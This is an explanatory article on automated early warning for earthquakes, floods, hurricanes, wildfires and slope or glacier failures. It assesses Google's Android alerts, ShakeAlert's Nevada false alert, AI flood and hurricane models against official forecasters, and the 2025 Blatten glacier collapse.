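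Another weakness of phones is that people pick them up. About two minutes after the Marmara earthquake, the system estimated an aftershock at magnitude 4.13 and sent no alert, while other agencies put it at between 4.7 and 5.9. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that people were handling their phones after the first alert, and that waves from the main earthquake were still interfering with the signal.

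Engineers have ways to reduce the problem. One of ShakeAlert's programs, FinDer, matches the pattern of shaking to a long line of broken fault instead of a single point. Another uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has shifted. Since 2018 Japan's weather agency has also run a method that forecasts the shaking at each place from what nearby stations are already recording, without estimating the earthquake's location or magnitude. This avoids errors from underestimating the magnitude, but it gives shorter warnings.

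### Google's account of its own system

Most of the published evidence on Android alerts comes from Google. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, was written mainly by Google staff. The company keeps its phone records private to protect users, so outsiders cannot fully repeat its analyses.

Over three years the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month, from magnitude 1.9 to 7.8. It sent about 18 million alerts a month, for about 60 of those earthquakes, across 98 countries. By July 2025 it had detected more than 18,000 earthquakes and sent 790 million alerts, according to *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), a post on Google's research blog.

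Three of the 1,279 events that set off alerts in the *Science* study were false, according to UNDEF's *Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas y baratas*, a reposted news report. That is a precision of 99.8%. Ars Technica's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* attributes two of the false alerts to thunderstorms and the third to a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once. The count excludes a false alert in Brazil in February 2025, after which Google shut down the service there, according to Android Central's *Earthquake Alerts*.

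A precision of 99.8% means that 99.8% of alerts were for real earthquakes. It doesn't measure whether the warnings were useful. The 2023 alert in Türkiye counts as a success by this measure, even though the system underestimated the earthquake's magnitude by about three units.

Google also reports that the median error in its first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 in three years. Moderate earthquakes greatly outnumber the largest ones, so the median is a poor guide to how the system handles a magnitude 7.8.

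More than 1.5 million people answered a survey attached to the alerts. Of these, 85% had felt shaking, and 36% said the alert came before it, 28% during it and 23% after it. Stogaitis reports that 85% still found the alerts very helpful, as did 79% of those who had felt nothing. The survey was voluntary, and people whose homes had collapsed were unlikely to answer it.

### Türkiye, Marmara and Venezuela

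Three earthquakes show how much the result can vary.

| | Türkiye, February 6, 2023 | Marmara, April 23, 2025 | Venezuela, June 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7.8 | 6.2 | 7.2, then 7.5 |
| Google's live estimate | 4.5 to 4.9 | 4.83, rising to 6.04 | No full record |
| Top-level alerts | 469 | Reached up to 117,000 people, late | 1.4 million people |
| People who should have had one | About 10 million | About 8 million | Unknown |
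| Alerts at all levels | About 500,000 | More than 16 million | 11.4 million |

In Türkiye the first earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m., when only a top-level alert would have woken people whose phones were on Do Not Disturb. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that the 10 million people within 98 miles (158 km) of the epicentre could have had up to 35 seconds of warning. For a second large earthquake later that day, Google sent 8,158 top-level alerts and just under four million lower-level ones. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people.

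Google had earlier told the BBC that its system "performed well". BBC reporters spent months looking for someone who had received a top-level alert before the first earthquake but found nobody. In the 2025 *Science* paper, Google's researchers attributed the failure to limits in the detection algorithm. When they revised the algorithm and replayed the first earthquake, it produced 10 million top-level alerts and 67 million lower-level ones. This is weaker evidence than success in a new earthquake would be, because the engineers had already studied this one.

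Phones could have given better warnings that night. Another app, Earthquake Network, gave up to 58 seconds of warning before strong shaking, according to *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024). Finazzi created the app, so this too is a developer's account of their own system. Only people who had installed the app could get its alerts.

In Venezuela, which has no national warning system, two earthquakes above magnitude 7 tested Google's revised system. BBC News Mundo's *Millones de teléfonos recibieron alerta sobre terremotos en Venezuela* (2026) reports Google's figures, including warning times from a few seconds to two minutes. Google sent 1.4 million top-level alerts, about 3,000 times as many as in the first Turkish earthquake. Its figures don't include how many Venezuelans felt strong shaking or how many of those people were alerted in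 time, so the hit rate can't be calculated from them. One user posted that the alert had put the magnitude at 6.2, a full unit below the first earthquake's actual magnitude.

### Two sets of figures for Marmara

Google has published two accounts of the Marmara earthquake that seem to conflict. In Stogaitis's blog post, the first alert went out 8.0 seconds after the earthquake began, Google delivered more than 11 million alerts, and people who felt moderate to strong shaking had between a few seconds and 20 seconds of warning. In the 2026 paper by Mousavi and colleagues, the system detected the earthquake after 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users, with a median warning of 56 seconds.

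The warning times differ mainly because they cover different people. The 56-second figure is the median for everyone who got a timely alert for weak shaking or more. Shaking travels at 3.5 km a second, so a person with that much warning was more than 200 km from the source and in little danger. Stogaitis's figure covers people closer to the source, where the shaking could do harm.

The two accounts also differ on the time of the first alert and the number of people it reached, and neither explains why. They may measure time from different starting points, or one may rely on preliminary data. The 2.7-second difference in alert time would move the edge of the blind zone by about 9 km.

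Mousavi and colleagues report that 90% of people who experienced at least weak shaking were in areas that got a timely alert, with a precision of 99%, but they calculated this from population maps, assuming everyone had an Android phone switched on and online. In the survey sent with the alert, 50.5% of 67,056 respondents said the alert came before the shaking, 26.9% during it and 22.6% after it.

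The 90% applies only to the lower-level alerts. About 8 million people experienced shaking of intensity 5 or more. At most 117,000 of them could have received a top-level alert, and it would have come 7 to 18 seconds too late. Most of the 8 million had already received the lower-level alert, which helped because the earthquake struck at 12:49 p.m. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night those alerts would largely have failed to wake people.

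### Lives saved

Many people believe that these alerts save lives, but nobody has measured how many. BBC News Mundo says Google's alerts probably prevented deaths and injuries in Venezuela, but gives no number. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, Mousavi, who works for both Google and Harvard, said the most straightforward evidence was social media videos in which the alert sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking begins. Such videos show that some people had time to act, but not what would have happened to them without the alert.

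A proper estimate of the alerts' benefit would compare injuries among people who did and did not get a warning, in similar buildings with similar shaking. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that this benefit remains difficult to measure.

The benefit also depends on how people use the warning time. After the Marmara alert, 20.9% of responses to the survey question about actions were "drop, cover and hold on", and 25.4% were sharing the alert. In many of the Venezuelan videos, people ran outside. That may be wise for someone on the ground floor of a weak building, but Mousavi and colleagues warn that trying to leave during the shaking can make things worse. At least 359 people were injured in Istanbul during the Marmara earthquake, mostly because of panic rather than damaged buildings. The survey cannot show whether the alerts added to that panic or reduced it.

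### The false alarm of December 4, 2025

At 8:07 a.m. on December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that had not happened. It placed the earthquake about 23 km east of Carson City, Nevada, and forecast moderate shaking in Carson City within about 7 seconds and light shaking in Reno within 12. Phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles (290 km) away, received alerts telling people to drop, cover and hold on, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*. A USGS geophysicist said the system had overestimated real earthquakes before but, to his knowledge, had never reported one that did not happen.

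The false alert came from five stations near the California-Nevada border. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery*, published on January 13, 2026, explains what went wrong at each.

- Three stations produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres.
- At the fourth, the seismometer itself malfunctioned.
- The fifth, in a built-up area, triggered on local noise. This is common, though the noise is rarely strong enough to matter.

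Requiring several stations to agree is a good safeguard if the stations fail independently, but a shared fault can defeat it. Suppose, for illustration, that each station gives a false trigger in one minute out of every 1,000. Four independent stations would all give false triggers in the same minute about once in two million years. If three of them share a link that fails at the same rate, a false alert needs only the link and the fourth station to fail in the same minute, which would happen about once every two years.

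In December 2024 a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck nearby, east of Carson City, and ShakeAlert sent its first message after 16.3 seconds. Its final message used data from 31 stations, according to a ShakeAlert (2024) summary, compared with five for the false earthquake. Software that checked whether other stations in the area had detected no shaking might have stopped the false alert, but waiting for their data would have delayed a true one.

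No one on duty could have caught the error beforehand either. McGuire said that the system is fully automated and that staff checked the data only after the alert had gone out. The USGS then cancelled the alert and deleted the earthquake from its website.

Six days later, five members of Congress asked the USGS what safeguards it had and whether it was considering more (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the error drew attention to the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies. The Interior Department, which oversees the USGS, called the cause "purely technical". The station-by-station account supports a technical cause, but it doesn't show whether more staff or money would have kept the links and instruments working.

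In its January statement, the USGS said that its safeguards had proved insufficient and that it was working on changes to how the software recognises and handles false triggers. It did not name any completed changes. The problem was not entirely new. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) lists the handling of spurious triggers among the issues revealed by a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024.

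In March 2026 the USGS's automatic detection system reported several non-existent earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8 in northern and central California, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). The false reports set off no phone alarms. The USGS and Rowe's laboratory plan to extend ShakeAlert to Nevada and to ask Congress for construction money in the 2028 fiscal year, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026). Rowe says the extension would require more stations in the state, which would give the software more readings to compare.

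People cause false alarms too. In October 2023 the organisers of a ShakeAlert drill scheduled a test message for 10:19 a.m., but phones around the Bay Area sounded at 3:19 a.m. because of a time zone mix-up.

### Alerts that brake trains

Some alerts go straight to machines, which can use a few seconds better than most people can. For example, a train moving at 108 km/h that slows by one metre per second every second takes 30 seconds to stop. A five-second alert would slow it only to 90 km/h, but it would have 31% less kinetic energy if it then derailed. A 20-second alert would slow it to 36 km/h.

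Japan's bullet trains have the longest record of responding automatically to earthquakes. Seismometers along the lines and the coast cut the power when they detect an earthquake, and the trains brake automatically. In the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011, which began far offshore, no bullet train carrying passengers derailed, although an empty test train did. But when a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck close to a line in Niigata in October 2004, a train travelling at about 200 km/h had almost no warning and derailed, though nobody on board was hurt. Another bullet train derailed in an earthquake off Fukushima in March 2022. Like phone alerts, automatic braking has a blind zone near the earthquake where the warning comes too late, so operators also strengthen viaducts and fit guards that keep derailed trains close to the track.

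Less evidence is available from the United States. The Bay Area's BART trains can slow automatically when BART receives a ShakeAlert message. BART received one five seconds before the magnitude 6.0 Napa earthquake of August 2014, according to RTInsights' *Earthquake Early Warning System*. The earthquake struck at 3:20 a.m., when BART was not carrying passengers, so it tested the delivery of the message more than the automatic braking.

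Lux and colleagues report that the Cape Mendocino earthquake was the first in which a ShakeAlert message set off an automatic warning system across an entire school district. The longest possible warning before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, depending on the place.

A machine also acts on a false alert as readily as on a true one. When a false alert went out on December 4, 2025, a Bay Area resident could see that the reported earthquake was in Nevada, too far away to matter much, and stay in bed. An automatic brake can't make that judgment, so its designers have to decide beforehand how much shaking, and how close, should trigger it.

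## How are floods, storms and wildfires forecast, and what do forecasters add?

Floods, storms and wildfires usually allow more warning time than earthquakes, from an hour or less for some flash floods to several days for a hurricane. Forecasters therefore often have time to review a computer's estimate before a warning goes out, and most weather services still work that way. But machine-learning models now beat the official forecast at some tasks, so weather services have to work out which parts of their work still need a person.

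### Rivers without gauges

Traditional flood models simulate how rain runs off the land into a river. Hydrologists tune each model to its river using years of gauge readings, but only a few percent of the world's river basins have a gauge. Poorer countries tend to have the fewest public gauge records, according to *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), so the people most exposed to floods often get the worst forecasts.

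Google's solution was to train one model on thousands of rivers at once. The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes data one day at a time and carries forward a running summary. The summary can come to reflect unmeasured conditions in a river basin, such as how wet the soil is or how much snow is left to melt.

For each of 5,680 gauges, the engineers supplied a year of daily weather over the land upstream, a weather forecast for the week ahead, and fixed facts about the basin, such as its size, elevation and soils. The network predicts the river's flow for each of the next seven days. During training, software compares the predictions with the gauge's records and adjusts the network to reduce the error, so the network learns how a basin's response to a storm varies with features such as its size and steepness.

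The network uses weather data and maps instead of river readings. These inputs exist for the whole planet, so the same network can forecast a river that nobody has ever measured. Google's earlier system, described in *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021), covered only large rivers with gauges and relied on recent readings from those gauges.

### Testing the river model

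To simulate rivers without gauges, Nearing and his co-authors randomly divided the gauges into groups and tested the model on each group after training it on the others. They tested only on years left out of the training data. They compared the model with GloFAS, the European Union's global flood forecasting system, which had an advantage because its operators had already tuned it at some of the test gauges.

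The researchers scored both systems with F1, which combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). They calculated it for floods of different return periods. A five-year flood, for example, is a flow the river exceeds about once every five years on average.

| Return period | Gauges where Google's model scored higher | Gauges where it scored at least as high |
|---|---|---|
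| 1 year | 64% | 65% |
| 2 years | 70% | 73% |
| 5 years | 60% | 73% |
| 10 years | 49% | 76% |

Ties are common for ten-year floods, probably because a few decades of records contain only three or four of them at each gauge. For floods with return periods of one to five years, Google's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates, or more so.

The scores were still low. For five-year floods, the model's average F1 ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the South West Pacific. A model with equal precision and recall and an F1 of 0.21 would catch about one flood in five, and about four in five of its warnings would be false. The random grouping may also overstate the model's accuracy in unmeasured regions, because a withheld gauge can have close neighbours in the training data, while an unmeasured region has none.

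It is also hard to say in advance which system to trust on a particular river. Nearing and colleagues trained a second program to predict which system would do better, based on a basin's geography. The program picked Google's model in 68% of the cases where GloFAS was better.

Google has since replaced the model. The first version used one network for past weather and another for the forecast period, and switching between them sometimes produced a spurious jump in the predicted river flow, which could set off a false alarm. The new version runs continuously through both periods and still works when some weather data are missing. In *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,223 basins. Compared with the old model's same-day estimates, it extended the reliable forecast by six days in basins with gauges but by only one day in basins without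 them. The researchers measured how closely the predicted flow followed the real flow, not how many floods the model detected.

Google publishes the forecasts on a free website, Flood Hub. It covered more than 80 countries in 2023 and 150 by March 2026.

### Flash floods and the news

Flash floods typically begin within six hours of heavy rain, often far from any gauge. Training a model to forecast them requires a long list of past floods, and no global list was long enough. GDACS, the disaster database of the United Nations and the European Commission, has about 10,000 entries and mainly covers major disasters.

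Google built its own list of floods, Groundsource, from news reports in 80 languages. Software translates each article into English, and Google's language model Gemini then checks whether it describes a real flood or only a warning or a policy meeting. Gemini also works out the date from phrases such as "last Tuesday" and identifies the streets or districts affected. Groundsource contains 2.6 million flood records since 2000.

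Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen (2026), in *Introducing Groundsource*, checked a sample of records by hand and found that 60% had both the place and the time right. They judged 82% accurate enough to use, such as those that named the correct district or gave a date within a day of the flood's peak. The rest, nearly one in five, could mislead the model. Random errors partly cancel out over millions of records, but gaps in press coverage do not.

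Google launched its flash-flood model, another LSTM, in March 2026. Its inputs are the past seven days of weather, a forecast for the next 24 hours, and local features such as building density, slope and how well the soil absorbs water. For each 20 km by 20 km square, it estimates the probability of a flash flood in the next 24 hours.

Google limits the forecasts to squares with more than about 100 people per square kilometre, or 40,000 people per square, because news reports are densest there. That leaves out much of the countryside, including places like rural Kerr County, Texas, where a flash flood killed more than 100 people in July 2025. The model also cannot predict floods from failed dams or levees, according to Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*

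### A rough comparison with US warnings

Google has published the flash-flood model's precision and recall only as coloured maps of countries, without overall figures. For comparison, Zlydenko and Cohen estimated that flash-flood warnings from the US National Weather Service have a precision of 44% and a recall of 22%. They say their model does about as well in much of South America and South-East Asia.

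The two products have different purposes, though. A Weather Service forecaster issues a flash-flood warning for a small area over the next few hours, often when radar already shows rain falling. To compare these warnings with the model's forecasts, Google converted them to the model's 20 km squares and 24-hour periods.

Suppose an official warning covers 40 square kilometres for three hours. Google's conversion expands it to 400 square kilometres for 24 hours, making the area multiplied by the duration 80 times as large. A flood in another valley that evening would count as a hit, although nobody there had a warning. The conversion also ignores the official warning's main strength, which is that people at a particular campsite can be told to move immediately.

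The 22% recall may be too low because Google measured it against GDACS, whose list of major disasters probably includes slow river floods, which the Weather Service covers with a separate type of warning. The precision is probably too low as well, because the press misses some floods. A fairer comparison would use the Weather Service's flood watches, which cover wider areas and longer periods.

NASA (2026) describes a machine-learning tool that uses data from satellite networks to help Weather Service meteorologists, who write those warnings, forecast flash floods.

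### How AI weather models work

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes. A supercomputer uses the equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day.

Engineers train an AI weather model on decades of past weather, rather than having it solve those equations. Given the state of the atmosphere at one moment, the model produces a good estimate of the state some hours later. It runs repeatedly on its own output to forecast days ahead. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that these models find patterns in the historical record too subtle for a person to extract.

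AI models still depend partly on physics, because physics models fill the gaps between observations in the records used for training. Training takes a lot of computing, but each forecast then takes far less than a conventional one, so forecasters can run many slightly different forecasts, known as an ensemble. If 300 of 1,000 runs predict hurricane winds in a city, the estimated probability is 30%, which an emergency manager can compare with the cost–loss ratio of an evacuation.

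That comparison depends on the quality of the ensemble. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI ensembles with the main European physics ensemble. The best AI ensemble, Google DeepMind's FGN, gave better probabilistic forecasts of location than the physics ensemble for 90% of the 2025 storms evaluated. The paper also found weaknesses in the AI models' forecasts of storm strength and in the spread of the ensembles. An ensemble with too little spread gives probabilities that are too close to 0% or 100%.

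AI weather models have tended to underestimate the strength of strong storms. One cause is that many are trained to minimise their average error. Suppose a storm with winds of 200 km/h is equally likely to hit either of two places, and the place it misses will be calm. The forecast with the smallest average squared error shows 100 km/h in both. Another cause is that the global weather records used for training are too coarse to capture the narrow ring of strongest wind around a hurricane's eye.

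*DaYu-TC* (2026) tries to address this problem by adding a detailed regional model to a global one. In a test on 16 western Pacific storms from 2023, its three-day forecasts of maximum wind had 12% less error than the European centre's high-resolution physics-based forecasts.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

After each season, the National Hurricane Center checks its forecasts against a revised record of each storm's path and strength. It first used AI models in its daily work in the 2025 season. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare the official forecasts with those from Google DeepMind's model for the same set of cases. The table gives their figures in kilometres.

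| Average error in 2025 | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, 36 hours ahead | 78 km | 64 km | 65 km | 64 km |
| Position, 72 hours | 151 km | 123 km | 97 km | 84 km |
| Position, 120 hours | 312 km | 321 km | 207 km | 162 km |
| Wind speed, 36 hours | 22 km/h | 21 km/h | 17 km/h | 19 km/h |
| Wind speed, 72 hours | 27 km/h | 27 km/h | 19 km/h | 24 km/h |
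| Wind speed, 120 hours | 38 km/h | 41 km/h | 26 km/h | 31 km/h |

DeepMind's model predicted where storms would go better than the forecasters did, except at the longest range in the Atlantic. Its wind speed predictions were about as good as theirs in the Atlantic and worse in the eastern Pacific. The five-day figures are based on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, and they leave out the season's first storms, which came before the model was available.

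Other AI models did less well. The AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm tracks very well in 2025 but had essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The centre's physics model also had little or no intensity skill, so the use of AI does not fully explain the poor intensity forecasts. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the AI model's intensity error to a third of its previous level in tests on 2025 storms. The correction does not yet apply to the ensemble forecasts.

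The Hurricane Center published its 2025 results at the end of March 2026, so official figures for 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports Franklin's unofficial figures up to September 6, 2026, in which DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones at five days. DeepMind's intensity forecasts were only about as good as the official ones.

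The Atlantic provided little evidence in 2026, with ten named storms and only one hurricane, Isaias, which struck near Destin, Florida, in October (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

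### Watching for smoke

Weather services can forecast the hot, dry, windy conditions in which fires spread, but not where a fire will start, so fire agencies also try to spot fires early, increasingly with cameras on towers and hilltops. The cameras photograph the landscape every minute or so, and a neural network, trained on pictures of smoke, flags anything similar. If two cameras photograph the same plume, its position is where their lines of sight cross. In California, a network of more than 1,000 cameras feeds such a system, and staff at the state fire agency check the flagged images before sending crews.

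These systems need very low false alarm rates because they examine so many pictures. Suppose 1,000 cameras each take one picture a minute, or 1.44 million a day. If the software wrongly marks one picture in 1,000, staff receive a false alarm every minute. At one in 100,000, they receive about 14 a day. If the network also catches five real fires a day, about 26% of its alarms are real.

Requiring smoke in two pictures in a row would prevent false alarms from brief events such as a flash of sunlight, but delay alerts by a minute. It would prevent few false alarms from fog, dust or steam, which can last for hours. A person can often tell these from smoke in seconds, so a human check takes little time.

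Camera operators often report how many fires their software found before the first emergency call. That number leaves out false alarms and missed fires, and it favours cameras in remote areas, where few people are around to call. A useful test would cover all fires, including those the cameras missed, and record when each one started, when the software flagged it and when the first call came.

### What forecasters add

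Hurricane forecasters start with several models that often disagree. Simple averages of these models are hard to outperform, and the National Hurricane Center also uses a weighted average, HCCA, which corrects for each model's past errors. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, said that single models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next and that specialists use their judgment to choose and blend them. Brown also said that a model's track forecast does not involve checking live aircraft and satellite data for the storm's current structure.

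The center's own scores are some of the best evidence on whether this judgment helps. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average error of its official forecasts three days ahead was 7% smaller than HCCA's for storm position and 18% smaller for wind. Cangialosi and colleagues also found that from 2023 to 2025 forecasters were better than the available models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in a day.

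In those results, forecasters improved on the older tools. Their track forecasts were less accurate than those of DeepMind's model in 2025, even though they could see its output for most of the season. In 2026 the center added the model to some of its averages, but DeepMind was still well ahead on track in the unofficial figures.

Part of the gap may be deliberate. Forecasters prefer to change a forecast gradually, in case a sudden shift in the models reverses six hours later. Suppose a city evacuates when the chance of hurricane winds passes 10%. A model that gives 8%, 13%, 7% and 12% in successive runs crosses that threshold three times in a day, and officials cannot evacuate residents and bring them back each time. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. From 2023 to 2025 they were steadier than those of the main physics models and HCCA, though that comparison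 does not include DeepMind's model.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Kauaʻi in Hawaii in September 2026, illustrates the trade-off. DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average track error but jumped about before settling on an eastward shift, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast had converged on the track sooner. This is evidence from only one storm, and software could also smooth a jumpy forecast, so steadiness alone is a weak reason to keep a person involved.

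Forecasters must also decide which places to warn. The Hurricane Center issues hurricane warnings about 36 hours before it expects dangerous winds to arrive. If it extended a warning beyond the expected danger zone by the average track error on each side, using DeepMind's 2025 Atlantic error instead of its own would shorten the warned coastline by about 26 km. A more accurate model can reduce unnecessary evacuations even if forecasters still choose the area to warn.

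Forecasters' local knowledge is harder to measure. In June 2026 Google released the code behind its river model so that national services could train it on their own data. Nearing and Cohen (2026) report in *The next chapter in flood resilience* that, in work with the Czech weather service, the model performed about as well as traditional models tuned to local rivers. This is Google's account of a joint project, and because it compares models with each other, it does not measure what the Czech forecasters contribute.

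Forecasters' work also takes time. The Hurricane Center releases each official forecast three hours after the time of the observations it is based on. Those three hours include gathering data and running models as well as human judgment. They are a small part of a 36-hour hurricane warning but half of the six hours within which a flash flood typically follows heavy rain.

WMO wants to keep official agencies at the centre of warning systems, and it also wants human oversight. Andrew Tupper, WMO's chief of early warning services, said in Fiji Sun's *‘Don’t switch your brain off’* (2026) that the organisation does not want advice reaching the public "without any human supervision". His two main reasons were that nobody can take an AI to court and that AI models are poor at recognising bad data, so they can produce completely unrealistic results from a faulty weather station.

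The second reason concerns accuracy, so weather services can test it by comparing forecasts with and without a human check. The first reason would hold even if the machine were always more accurate, but it requires only that some agency answer for the warning, which the agency could do with a person either in the loop or on the loop.

Zlydenko and Cohen list the need for professional hydrologists to interpret the data as an obstacle to extending flash-flood warnings worldwide. In countries with few forecasters, a weather service may have nobody on duty at night, and requiring a human check could then delay warnings until morning.

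## How do machines warn that a slope, dam or bridge is about to fail?

Slopes, dams and bridges often move, crack or leak before they fail, and instruments can measure changes too small for a person to see. If the changes build up over weeks, engineers have time to study the data before anyone has to leave. Some structures break within seconds, though, so people are safe only if someone acted on an earlier sign.

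### What the instruments measure

Most monitoring tracks movement. Survey markers and satellite-positioning receivers show how far single points have shifted. An inclinometer, a tilt sensor that engineers lower down a borehole, shows how deep the sliding layer lies. Radar covers a whole hillside at once by sending out waves and recording the point in the wave's cycle at which each echo returns. If the ground has moved towards the radar since the last scan, the echo returns slightly earlier in the cycle, and software converts the difference into a distance. *Monitoring of the "Kleines Nesthorn" and of the Birch Glacier* (Carrel, Gassner and colleagues, 2026) describes a ground-based radar that works from up to 5 km away, in rain, fog or darkness.

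Satellites can do the same with no equipment on the ground, but they work best for slow movement. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites use a wavelength of about 5.5 cm, so a movement of 2.8 cm towards the satellite shifts the echo by one full cycle. A slope moving 10 mm a day would move 12 cm in the 12 days between two images, which is more than four cycles, and the software cannot determine how many full cycles have passed. According to the European Space Agency's *Satellite radars reveal early signs of slope instability*, Europe's ground-motion maps also have trouble with dense vegetation and high mountains.

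Strain gauges measure how much a piece of steel or concrete stretches under load. Optical fibres can do this over long distances, because stretching or shaking the glass changes the laser light that scatters back from each point along it. Accelerometers record vibration.

Piezometers measure water pressure inside a dam or slope. Rising water pressure pushes the grains of soil apart and weakens the friction between them, so the readings can reveal a loss of strength before anything moves. For example, if the weight above a layer presses on it with 200 kilopascals and the water pushes back with 80, the grains press together with 120. With a typical friction coefficient of 0.58, the layer can then resist about 70 kilopascals of sliding stress. If the water pressure rises to 120, that resistance drops by a third, to about 46.

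### Forecasting the date of a collapse

A slope close to failure tends to speed up, and the faster it moves, the faster it speeds up. In 1985 the Japanese researcher T. Fukuzono used this pattern to forecast when a slope would collapse. In the simplest version, the acceleration is proportional to the square of the speed v, with a constant A that differs from slope to slope:

dv/dt = A × v²

The reciprocal of the speed, 1/v, then changes at a constant rate:

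d(1/v)/dt = −(1/v²) × dv/dt = −A

So a graph of 1/v against time is a falling straight line. When the line reaches zero, the theoretical speed is infinite, which in practice means the slope has collapsed. If the speed at the start is v₀, the line reaches zero at time 1 ÷ (A × v₀).

Suppose a slope moves 10 mm a day on day 0 and 20 mm a day on day 5. The reciprocal of its speed falls from 0.10 to 0.05 in five days, or 0.01 a day, so at that rate it would reach zero on day 10.

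| Day | Speed (mm a day) | 1 ÷ speed | Total movement since day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 mm |
| 5 | 20 | 0.05 | 69 mm |
| 8 | 50 | 0.02 | 161 mm |
| 9 | 100 | 0.01 | 230 mm |
| 9.9 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 461 mm |

Halfway to the collapse, the slope has moved only 7 cm, which a person standing on it could easily miss.

Small errors in early readings can change the forecast by many days. On day 1 the slope in the table moves at 11.1 mm a day. If engineers had only the readings from days 0 and 1, they would forecast a collapse on day 21 if the second reading was 0.6 mm a day too low, and on day 7 if it was 0.6 mm a day too high. They therefore fit the line through many readings and give a range of dates, which narrows as the slope speeds up and less warning time remains.

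The method works only if the slope accelerates in roughly this way. Many slopes speed up after heavy rain and slow down again as they dry, so the forecast date keeps moving back. An earthquake can bring down a slope that was hardly moving, and brittle material may break after moving only a few millimetres. Instruments can also take readings too rarely. For example, a satellite that passes every 12 days might record nothing during the ten days in the table.

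A glacier's speed can rise and fall in pulses as it accelerates, which complicates prediction. *Icequakes coupled with surface displacements for predicting glacier break-off* (Faillettaz, Sornette and Funk, 2010) examined a hanging glacier on the Weisshorn in Switzerland that broke off in 2005, using 25 days of data on its movement and its icequakes, which are small tremors from cracking ice. The data ended three days before the break-off. The pulses in speed matched changes in the tremors, which became more frequent as the break-off approached. Recording both gives engineers a way to check whether a change in speed is part of a real failure.

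### Blatten, May 2025

On May 28, 2025, the Birch Glacier collapsed onto the Swiss village of Blatten and buried about 130 houses. *Reconstructing the 2025 Nesthorn-Birchgletscher hazard cascade* (Jacquemart, Brondex and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 9 million cubic metres of rock and ice came down. CNR-IRPI's *The exceptional ice-rock avalanche of Blatten in Valais (CH)* gives the avalanche's speed as 200 km/h. The authorities had evacuated the village's roughly 300 residents nine days earlier, and the only person killed was a 64-year-old shepherd outside the evacuation zone.

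Specialists have closely observed the Birch Glacier in Switzerland and the mountain above it since two avalanches damaged local infrastructure in the 1990s, according to *What glacier researchers know about the collapse of the Birch Glacier* (2025), published by WSL, the Swiss research institute for forests, snow and landscape. The glacier's front advanced by about 50 metres from 2019, while most Swiss glaciers shrank.

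The first sign of the final collapse was a small rockfall above the village, which a part-time observer for the avalanche warning service reported on May 14, according to *Alpine communities face uncertain future after 2025 glacier collapse* (2025). The evacuation on May 19 relied on an analysis of an imminent, very large rockfall, wrote Jan Beutel (2025), who researches satellite-positioning sensors for mountains and also mentioned a sensor on the site. The disaster was somewhat different, because rockfalls piled about 4 million cubic metres of debris onto the glacier, which then gave way under the weight. The specialists didn't need to predict that sequence exactly, because the same evacuation protected people from both events.

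The monitoring company Geoprevent installed its radar on the day of the evacuation, so the radar could not have prompted it. Geoprevent's *Monitoring Kleines Nesthorn, Lötschental* reports unusually fast movement in the first results, and the authorities then published the data to explain why people had to stay away. In the last hours, a camera installed one day before the collapse showed the glacier moving several tens of metres a day.

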